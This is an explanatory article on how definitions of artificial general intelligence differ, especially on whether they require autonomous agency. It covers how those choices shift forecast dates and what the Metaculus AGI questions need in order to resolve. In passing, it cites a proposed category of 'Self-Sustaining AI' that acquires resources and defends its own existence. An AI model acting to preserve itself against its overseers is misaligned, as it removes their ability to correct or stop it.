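# Definitions of artificial general intelligence in forecasts, and how requiring an agent changes the date

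## What do "AGI", "agent" and "scaffold" mean in a forecast?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Researchers, companies and forecasters use different thresholds for AGI, and the date they expect depends on the threshold. An especially important difference is whether the definition requires an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and reacting to their results. Some definitions instead include any system that can answer questions and solve set problems well enough.

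### Origin of the term

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), where Mark Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and thinking machines could set off a new arms race. Gubrud defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that roughly match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in almost any stage of industrial or military work. The examples included managing a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. Gubrud added that such systems need not be "conscious".

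The term spread after it was coined separately. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He says he never loved the name, because no real system is totally general and nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is.

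The term "AGI" caught on because it expressed a complaint some researchers had about their field. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that some researchers of the time felt their colleagues had settled for machines that master one task, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and had lost sight of broadly capable ones. Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the book, makes the same contrast between AGI and "narrow AI". It describes the goal as software that solves complex problems in many domains and "controls itself autonomously", with thoughts, worries and feelings of its own.

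That is much more than Gubrud had in mind. Gubrud's machine would have to act, for example by flying an aeroplane, but it could do so entirely on orders. The disagreement over how much self-direction the definition should require is therefore about as old as the term. Wang and Goertzel still reported no consensus on the precise definition in *Introduction*, the first chapter of a 2012 volume on the theory of AGI, and treated it as part of the field's subject matter.

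People have since proposed many more definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, calls AGI "a family of related concepts". *AGI*, an overview by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, shows how widely these concepts differ. It lists thresholds of human-level performance alongside purely economic ones, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output.

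Forecasters can also mean different events by "arrival". Sarma and colleagues separate when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and from when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

### How a timeline forecast works

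A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date of an event. It starts from a question ("When will an AI system first do X?") and resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding whether the event has happened. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, specifies its questions so that everyone can tell, beforehand and afterwards, which outcomes count. Only its administrators can resolve a question, and its guidance for question writers rules out most questions that would take an administrator more than about fifteen minutes to settle.

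The question "Has AGI arrived?" would take a long time to settle, so forecasting platforms ask about criteria that can be checked. Sarma and colleagues argue that this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions, because a narrower set of requirements is easier to meet. The argument is sound but incomplete, since a checkable list can also include a difficult item, such as a robotics task, that keeps the question from resolving after AI has met the other criteria.

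Each forecaster spreads probability over the possible dates. Metaculus scores the forecast by how much probability it placed on the actual date, so someone who puts all of it on 2030 scores badly if the event comes in 2036. Metaculus also publishes a community prediction, which is a median of the individual forecasts that gives recent ones more weight.

The median of a forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Half the probability falls after that date, and some of that half may be the probability that the event never happens. A forecaster whose median is 2035 can therefore think the event is quite unlikely to happen in 2035 itself.

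A single date leaves out much of a forecast, as an example in the philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) shows. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. The median was 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord remarks that if this forecast is shortened to "4 years", almost everyone will hear "between 3 and 5 years".

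Newspapers have made a related mistake. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), Kokotajlo's group complained that several articles had compared its old most-likely year with its new median, which made its change of mind look larger than it was. Medians can, however, move quickly. Kokotajlo's median for one milestone went from late 2029 to mid 2028 within about three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The milestone is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A shift like that does not show that the earlier forecast was mistaken, because a median summarizes what someone believes given the evidence at the time.

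### Non-agentic and agentic systems

If someone asks a non-agentic system, or tool, to plan four days in Lisbon in May for under €900, it returns a plan with suitable flights, a hotel near the river and an order in which to see the sights. Even if the plan is excellent, the traveller still has to open the airline's website and, if the cheap fare has gone, come back with another question.

An agentic system gets the same request, along with a web browser, the traveller's calendar and a payment card. It finds that the fare has risen, moves the trip by a day, pays, and files the confirmations. Two days before departure, the airline cancels the flight. The tool does nothing because nobody has asked it to. The agent reads the notice, works out which other flights still fit the hotel booking, rebooks, applies for the refund and warns the hotel of a late arrival. Both systems may know the same amount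 about travel, but the tool's user has to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it, while the agent handles all of this itself.

*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) also does not count a chatbot alone as agentic. Its example of an agentic system is one that takes a single high-level request, then searches for papers, filters them and summarises the findings.

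Being an agent is a matter of degree, though. Systems vary in how long a task they can handle, how freely they choose the steps, and how much supervision they need. A travel program that asks permission before every payment is less of an agent than one that can spend a budget freely, and a program that can manage a weekend trip may lose track of a six-month tour. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much the system can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality. For autonomy they adapt the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars, which starts at a level where the human driver does everything. A system can be high on one dimension and low on another. For example, a Go-playing program has high autonomy because it chooses every move without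 help, but low generality because it can only play Go.

The condition "AGI must be an agent" is too vague to use in a forecast until someone specifies how long the task is and how much help the system may have.

Agency in this sense doesn't require an inner life, including the worries and feelings that Pennachin and Goertzel wrote into their definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that their agents need not have mental states like those of people; a robot can move around a room and do complicated work there without anything resembling human beliefs. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) likewise notes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do. An agent doesn't need fixed desires either. The Lisbon agent has no goal left once the traveller is home. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents as pursuing goals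 that users often specify in ordinary language, and the next user can specify a different one.

### Model, system and scaffold

A model is a trained network that turns an input into an output. People nearly always use it as part of a larger system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes a definition under which ChatGPT is such a system, because it combines a model with components such as a chat interface and web access.

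A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, so the model can use the result of one step in the next. In the Lisbon example, the scaffold would operate the browser, pass the airline's notice to the model and make the rebooking the model selects. Some writers call this software a harness or a wrapper. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "harness" for the part that translates the model's outputs into actions and "scaffold" for the part that supplies tools and services.

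That work also cautions that putting such software around a language model is necessary for a competent agent but not sufficient. A weak model with a browser and a payment card may still book the wrong flight. Even so, the distinction between a model alone and a model in a scaffold affects forecast dates, since the same model might fail a forecasting question alone but satisfy it inside a good scaffold. Resolution criteria have to specify which of the two they mean.

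### The ordering rule

If every system that meets an agentic definition of AGI (B) also meets a non-agentic one (A), then the first system to meet B will also meet A, so A will arrive no later than B. Any future in which B arrives by 2040 is therefore also one in which A does. Whatever the evidence, the probability of A by any date must be at least as high as the probability of B by that date, and A's median arrival date cannot be later than B's.

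The numbers below are invented. Definition A covers any system that matches experts on set questions and problems in every field. Definition B also requires the system to complete month-long projects without supervision.

| Probability of arrival | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: answers and solves at expert level | 30% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| B: meets A and completes month-long projects alone | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

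This forecaster's median is 2035 for A and 2040 for B. The difference within a column is the probability that, at that date, the world has an A-system but no B-system yet. It is 20% in 2035 and 10% in 2050.

The five years between the medians may differ from the time the forecaster expects to pass between the two arrivals. For example, a forecaster might consider three futures equally likely. A comes in 2030 and B in 2038 in the first, 2034 and 2035 in the second, and 2040 and 2041 in the third. The medians are 2034 for A and 2038 for B, four years apart, but in two of the three futures B arrives just one year after A.

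Consistent forecasts must follow the rule, but published ones can appear to break it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. If full automation means only that machines *could* carry out every occupation, its date should not be later, because occupations are made up of tasks. Sarma and colleagues take it to require deployment in the economy as well, which removes the conflict.

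When neither definition contains the other, the rule doesn't determine which will be met first. A company might earn $100 billion from chatbots that couldn't finish a month's project, or a laboratory might first build a system that can finish such projects but hasn't earned anything. This is also true of many comparisons between agentic and non-agentic AGI. A question about unsupervised office work at the level of an ordinary employee might well resolve before one about written answers at the level of the world's best experts, because it requires agency but sets a lower standard for everything else. The gap between two dates measures the effect of requiring an agent only when the rest of the definition stays the same. Even then, the rule gives only the direction of the effect, and its size could be zero if the first system to meet A already has a scaffold that lets it meet B.

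## Which definitions of AGI require a system to act on its own?

OpenAI's definition of AGI requires autonomy. Google DeepMind's puts autonomy on a separate scale, and a definition built on human intelligence tests barely measures it. A system can therefore be AGI under one definition but not another, even if everyone agrees about what it can do. This is partly why, in 2026, some people announced that AGI had arrived while others denied it.

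### Definitions that require autonomy

OpenAI's charter (2018), which METR quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition leaves open how long a system must work without help, which humans it must outperform, and whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or money. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that such unstated choices largely determine whether a system qualifies.

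How much the word "autonomous" adds to the charter's definition depends on what "work" means. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes the charter to mean that employers would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. A bookkeeper has to notice that an invoice is missing, chase the supplier and close the accounts on time, so an AI that replaced bookkeepers would have to be an agent even if the charter didn't mention autonomy. But if "work" means separate tasks, "autonomous" excludes a system that reconciles any account perfectly but needs a person to hand it each one.

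METR uses "AGI" for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including "complex, months-long projects". This definition implies autonomy without using the word "autonomous", because a system that automates a project lasting months has to choose its own steps and deal with whatever goes wrong. Forecasters can use it more easily than OpenAI's definition because it gives at least a rough length for the task.

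*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) scores autonomy numerically and requires a minimum score for "Full AGI". It also sets minimums for generality, because autonomy alone means little. Level 0, for programs that follow a fixed script, requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted work, while Level 1, for agents built on language models, requires only 0.5 on bounded tasks. A script that pays the same bill every month needs no supervision, but it fails if the bill's format changes.

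### Google DeepMind's separate scales

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues set out in *Position* (2023), rates systems by generality (the range of non-physical tasks they can do, including learning new skills) and performance (how well they do them). An "Emerging" AGI matches or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person at most tasks. A "Competent" one at least matches the median adult who has the relevant skill, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone.

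Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is the closest match for most earlier definitions. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as only "Emerging", because these systems were competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks. According to Todd, the framework's 2025 update still listed "Competent AGI" as not yet achieved.

Autonomy has its own six levels, which describe how a person and an AI system divide the work. The last column lists the systems that Morris and colleagues think would probably make each level practical.

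| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Likely with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching on paper | No AI |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when someone asks | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
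| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does subtasks | AI-led scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | Autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues use separate scales for capability and autonomy because greater capability makes more autonomy possible but not necessary. Designers and users decide how much autonomy to allow. Morris and colleagues compare this to a car that can drive itself anywhere, whose owner might still drive by hand to teach a learner, for pleasure, or because extreme weather has made the sensors unreliable. Likewise, a company could use an AGI only as a consultant. It would still be an AGI, because the definition is based on what a system could do, not how people deploy it.

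This is a good argument about permission, but an agent also needs the ability to act on its own. Morris and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that the higher autonomy levels may only work well if a system knows, for instance, when to ask a person for help. A system that couldn't finish long projects would also score lower on performance, since skilled adults regularly finish them. How much lower depends on which tasks the test includes. Morris and colleagues chose not to propose a test, so anyone forecasting "Competent AGI" has to decide how many long projects to include.

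The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to turn the money into $1 million over several months. That requires an agent, yet Morris and colleagues match his definition to "Competent AGI", well below the level at which they expect full autonomy, so a definition's level doesn't show whether it requires an agent. They put OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at "Exceptional". On their reading, a forecaster who switches from "Competent AGI" to OpenAI's definition is asking for much more skill as well as more autonomy, so the difference between the two dates wouldn't measure the effect of autonomy alone.

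### A score based on human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The paper measures this using ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each broad ability counts for 10% of the total score and consists of narrower abilities with their own points. A grader gives the system tasks, awards the points and adds them up. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

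They scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
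| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth 10%, split among deduction (2%), induction (4%), guessing what other people know or believe (2%), planning (1%) and adaptation (1%). GPT-5 scored 7%, with half the points for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights for the score would be reasonable and that different graders may reach different totals. Todd expected the later GPT-5.4 to do better inside a scaffold (software built around the model), especially on memory, though he doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. Hendrycks and colleagues might not give such a system full credit, since they use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds such as feeding a model enormous amounts of text when it can't store new memories.

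Autonomy hardly affects the total score. In the sample planning task, the system plans a 14-day trip to three European cities around the available flights and a meeting with a friend. It only has to write the itinerary, as the non-agentic system did for Lisbon, and GPT-5 gets the full 1%. The adaptation task is slightly closer to what an agent does, because the system sorts cards by a rule it must work out from feedback on its earlier choices. Long-term memory, which is worth ten times as much as either task, would help an agent keep track of a project over several weeks, but none of the sample tasks requires a system to run such a project.

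Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately don't require AGI to act on its own. They have separate names for other kinds of advanced AI, and say that some could arrive before AGI and some after it. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate autonomously for as long as it likes, acquire resources and defend its existence. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They use "AGI" to mean AI that matches a human mind, and say that a system's AGI score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

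### A system with a high score and no autonomy

An AI system that gets full marks for nine of the ten abilities and nothing for long-term memory storage scores 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this combination, which they compare to amnesia. Suppose a curator has six months to put on a museum exhibition and uses this system. Every morning the curator has to explain again which owners have agreed to lend their paintings. The system can't run the exhibition, so it fails OpenAI's test.

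If engineers fix the system's memory, its score rises to 100% and it is an AGI by this definition. It remembers every lender and writes an excellent letter or floor plan whenever the curator asks, but it does nothing between requests. In the fourth month, a lender emails to withdraw the most important painting. The email sits unread until the curator opens it, asks the system for alternatives, picks one and requests a letter to its owner. The curator is still running the exhibition, so the system isn't "highly autonomous" and still fails OpenAI's test.

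It could also fail for a reason unrelated to autonomy, because the score leaves out specialised professional knowledge. A system with 100% might be unable to tell a genuine painting from a good forgery. An autonomous system that outperformed people at most jobs but couldn't process sound would score no more than 90%. Since a system can meet either definition without meeting the other, the ordering rule doesn't determine which one AI will meet first.

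### RAND's definition and its three stages

In a report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues use "AGI" mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields. They call this similar to the definition in OpenAI's charter, but they omit "highly autonomous" and say they are emphasising "measurable task performance rather than autonomous goal-pursuit". The museum's system might qualify if it also had enough professional knowledge, because it could do each part of the work when the curator asked.

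Sarma and colleagues treat autonomous goal-pursuit as a separate definition of AGI, under which a system forms and pursues complex goals without people specifying the methods. They cite "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, as a framework that includes autonomous goal-pursuit. The framework as a whole does include it, but Morris and colleagues conclude that AGI is "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy".

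The RAND report treats the three meanings of "arrival" as stages: capability (the system exists), deployment (people use it widely) and societal transformation (it measurably affects society). Even the first stage may be hard to confirm, since benchmarks mostly test narrow skills. The delays between stages vary widely. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch.

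These stages describe how far a capability has spread, not whether the system is an agent. An unreleased agent that can run month-long projects in a laboratory would be at the capability stage, while a chatbot that only answers questions but has hundreds of millions of users would be at the deployment stage. A translation program could reach the third stage by putting many translators out of work, without pursuing a goal. A forecaster who predicts that "AI will run projects by 2030" therefore still has to specify whether they mean in one laboratory or in most offices.

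DeepMind's autonomy levels describe how people use a system, which is easy to confuse with whether the system is able to act. If a company restricts a capable agent to answering questions, the agent has a low autonomy level even though it is already able to act.

### The 2026 dispute over whether AGI exists

In a comment published in *Nature* in early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current language models are already AGI. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, they define general intelligence by breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance in each). They don't require AI to be perfect or good at everything, since no human is.

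Chen and colleagues consider three tiers of evidence for AGI. The lowest is ordinary conversation, as in the Turing test. In that test, a person exchanges messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In one version, people took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few humans make. They say that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is enough to count as AGI.

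According to Johnson, they answer the objection that language models lack agency by arguing that growing autonomy makes careful design and regulation more urgent but doesn't make a system more intelligent. They make a similar argument about having a body, pointing out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

This is a reasonable view of intelligence, since a person who could answer any question but never started anything would still be very intelligent. However, OpenAI's definition requires autonomy as well as ability, so a system could be as intelligent as Chen and colleagues believe and still not meet it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the comment, makes the related complaint that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

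In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the original standards included "autonomous goal-directed behavior". They also say language models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and need people to set their tasks and correct their work.

Early definitions differed on whether a system had to act on its own. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted software that controls itself, and a well-known 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. But Gubrud's earlier definition didn't require machines to set their own goals. People who say that later definitions weakened the original standard are therefore only partly right, because there was never a single original standard.

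Todd also concludes that AGI hasn't arrived, but relies more on what the models of early 2026 could do. He says they were expert at coding tasks that took several hours, but worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They were also poor at simple web navigation and at dealing with people who tried to scam them.

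Some people respond that the models are already intelligent enough and only need the right scaffold. Todd answers that some of the gaps look like missing skills, and that even if a scaffold would close them, AGI doesn't exist until somebody builds that scaffold. Experiments can test whether skills are missing, but whether a model that lacks only a scaffold counts as AGI depends on the definition. It doesn't count if AGI means a complete system, but it might if AGI means a model with the potential to become one.

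The argument resumed in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared the start of the "AGI era". Marcus (2026) disputed this on 3 September in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. The ARC Prize organisation had just reported that Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests systems in environments new to them, and 99% with a different scaffold. Marcus found this impressive but didn't accept it as proof of AGI. He suspected Astra would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

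Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) links his statement to Astra's launch as well. Marcus's objection to Brockman applies equally to Huang.

Huang had made similar claims before, on different grounds. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that in March he pointed to the success of the AI agent OpenClaw and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. In August he told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone and that it had already arrived for certain tasks. Running a company would require an agent, but "certain tasks" might not, and AI that is general only for certain tasks isn't general in any of the senses above. TechSpot also stresses that Huang has chips to sell;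 OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to check which definition he is using.

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that language models become unreliable when a problem differs slightly from what they know, while Chen and colleagues credit them with real competence across many fields. Tests on new problems can help settle that. Tests can also show whether AI can manage a bathroom renovation, and the answer may change with each new model. Todd was writing about GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out before Astra. But whether a system that never sets its own goals counts as AGI depends on the definition, so no test can settle it.

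Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against several definitions of AGI. The claim was that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only under a definition based on task performance, and failed under definitions based on levels of capability, human intelligence tests, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. The answer was unclear under an economic definition because there wasn't enough evidence that AI could replace workers. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is an illustration more than a measurement, but it shows that people can agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether current AI is AGI if they define AGI differently.

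### A definition with legal force

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained a clause about AGI, which gave the definition legal force. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that the two companies had defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits, a definition that both METR and Hendrycks and colleagues cite. Aguilera Briones points out that nobody can settle a contractual right that depends on AGI until the parties have defined AGI.

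Unlike the definition in OpenAI's charter, the reported one is a profit figure, and it doesn't require autonomy or even generality. The figure is more practical for a contract, because accountants can check it much more easily than they can decide whether a system is "highly autonomous". But Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone also generates billions of dollars and isn't generally intelligent. A company could reach the threshold with a popular chatbot, or build a highly autonomous system and miss the threshold because it charged too little.

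### The definitions compared

| Definition of AGI | Does it require autonomy? | Do its proponents say it has been met? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most valuable work | Yes | OpenAI's president announced an "AGI era" in September 2026 |
| METR: AI that automates nearly all non-physical work, including months-long projects | Yes, in effect | No, METR calls AGI hypothetical |
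| Quattrociocchi and colleagues: robust, flexible ability with goal-directed behaviour | Yes | No |
| Morris and colleagues: "Competent AGI", at least as good as the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | No, autonomy has a separate scale | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% across ten mental abilities | Barely, planning counts for 1% | No, GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 |
| Sarma and colleagues: most economically valuable work, at or above human level | No | No, they treat it as a future event |
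| Chen and colleagues: broad and deep ability, comparable to an individual human's | No | Yes, in early 2026 |

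## What has to happen for the public AGI questions to resolve?

Metaculus has two widely quoted questions about AGI, one on when the first "weakly general" AI system will be announced and the other on when the first "general" one will be. To resolve either question, a single system must pass four tests. Three require only good answers. The fourth requires some ability to act, which means playing a video game for the weaker question and building a model car for the stronger one. Neither question requires an AI to work independently for weeks.

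### The weaker question

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, chose tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. In the wording that Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, the system must:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that could pass as human in a text conversation
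- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun
- do as well as the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics (a score of 600 in 2016), working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

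A system that only answers questions could pass the first three tests. For a Winograd schema such as "The vase wouldn't fit in the box because it was too small", the system only has to say that "it" means the box.

AI has probably passed the first two tests. Judges usually took GPT-4.5 for the human in the Turing test mentioned earlier, though that wasn't a Loebner contest. Blockchain News reports strong results on Winograd-style tasks and says OpenAI's documentation put GPT-4's SAT score near or above the threshold. Blockchain News isn't an authoritative source, but GPT-4 came out in 2023 and models have improved a great deal since.

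The SAT criterion allows at most nine SAT exams in a model's training data. A model trained on much of the web may well exceed that limit, and outsiders can't check unless the developer publishes the data. A model could therefore be far better at mathematics than the criterion requires and still not meet it.

Of the four criteria, the game is the hardest to meet by only answering questions. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* explains that many learning programs begin by pressing buttons at random and then repeat whatever earned points. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to get past many ladders, ropes and enemies before earning any points, so random play rarely earns any. OpenAI avoided the problem by starting practice games from points along a recorded demonstration. That wouldn't meet the criterion, because a player with the standard controls can't choose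 where to start.

Knowing what to do in the game isn't enough either. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o on seven difficult Atari games, giving it images from each game and only a list of available actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o worked out that it should fetch the key but consistently failed to do so. Someone could ask such a model for each button press and enter it by hand, but that person would be doing the work of a scaffold.

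Specialised programs can explore the whole level, though usually not fast enough. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares two such programs, neither of which could attempt the SAT. One uses a new search method, and the other is Go-Explore, an established method that records the places it has reached and continues exploring from them. Go-Explore found all 24 rooms in 62% of runs, and the new method in 60%. Go-Explore's successful runs took a median of 42 million frames. If these are the game's own frames, at 60 a second, that is about 194 hours of play, nearly twice the limit.

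A general model might now do better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, in game-like environments that were new to it. It worked out the rules of each environment and wrote them down in its own shorthand. A model that learns that efficiently should need much less than 100 hours for Montezuma's Revenge. But the game also requires well-timed jumps, and a result on a different test can't resolve the question.

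To resolve the question, someone has to demonstrate a system that meets the criteria, or its developers have to state credibly that it can. An AI company may see little point in testing its best model on an old Atari game, and even less in revealing how many SAT exams were in the training data. The question could therefore stay open for some time after a capable system exists. If people later agree that the system qualifies, the official date will be the day someone first publicly described it and its capabilities, which may be well before the decision.

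### The stronger question

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set harder tests, which only some humans need to be able to pass. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves the wording of the first three as of March 2026. The fourth appears in *Forecasting AGI*, a post that Longterm Wiki also quotes. The system must:

- pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine
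- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, by following instructions written for people
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in many subjects that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020
- solve at least 90% of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark, with one attempt at each.

The post also mentions a minimum of 75% in every MMLU subject, which the March 2026 wording does not include. The change is small, but it means forecasts from different years may not be about exactly the same event.

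A system that only answers questions could pass every test except assembling the car. For a programming problem, it only has to return the code, which someone else can run. But the assembly criterion requires the system to work "autonomously" once it has suitable robotic hardware. A tool could write flawless instructions for building the car and still fail, because it wouldn't detect problems during assembly, such as a dropped screw.

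The car task requires robotics as well as agency. An AI that could run a company by email for months without help wouldn't meet the criterion if it couldn't assemble the car. The stronger question could therefore stay open even after AI has automated most office work.

Metaculus still listed the question as open in early December 2026. The MMLU score isn't the obstacle, since leading models have exceeded 90% for some time. The programming criterion probably isn't either, because Todd considered the models of early 2026 expert at coding tasks that took several hours, and APPS problems are much shorter. That leaves the car and the two-hour conversation. The conversation is partly a matter of incentives. If a judge asks how to make a chemical weapon, an ordinary chatbot gives a polite refusal that sounds nothing like a person, so someone would have to build a version that is good at pretending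 to be human and then organise the test.

| Question | Criterion | Could a system that only answers meet it? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Loebner-type Turing test | Yes | Probably met |
| Weaker | Winograd schemas | Yes | Probably met |
| Weaker | SAT mathematics | Yes | Score reached, but training data hard to check |
| Weaker | Montezuma's Revenge | No | Main obstacle |
| Stronger | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Yes | Unclear |
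| Stronger | Model car | No | Unclear, probably the main obstacle |
| Stronger | MMLU | Yes | Met |
| Stronger | APPS | Yes | Probably met |

Even the two tests that require action don't require much independence, unlike running the museum exhibition for six months. The weaker question limits practice to 100 hours, so a system that learns the game in an afternoon does better than one that needs four days. Building the car could take a hobbyist many evenings, but the kit comes with instructions for every step.

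### What counts as a "unified" system?

Both questions require "a single unified software system". In the weaker question, this means the system should be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game. The wording Our World in Data reproduces also rules out a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above".

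Suppose a company connects a language model to a separate network that can play only Montezuma's Revenge. The language model answers the SAT and Winograd questions and chats with the judges. When somebody asks it to play the game, the software connecting the two starts the other network and shows the language model the screen so it can describe what is happening.

This system is arguably unified. The question is about a software *system*, which can have several parts. As in the question's examples, this one can explain its answer to an SAT problem and say that the explorer has just picked up a key and is heading for a door. People also use specialised tools, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

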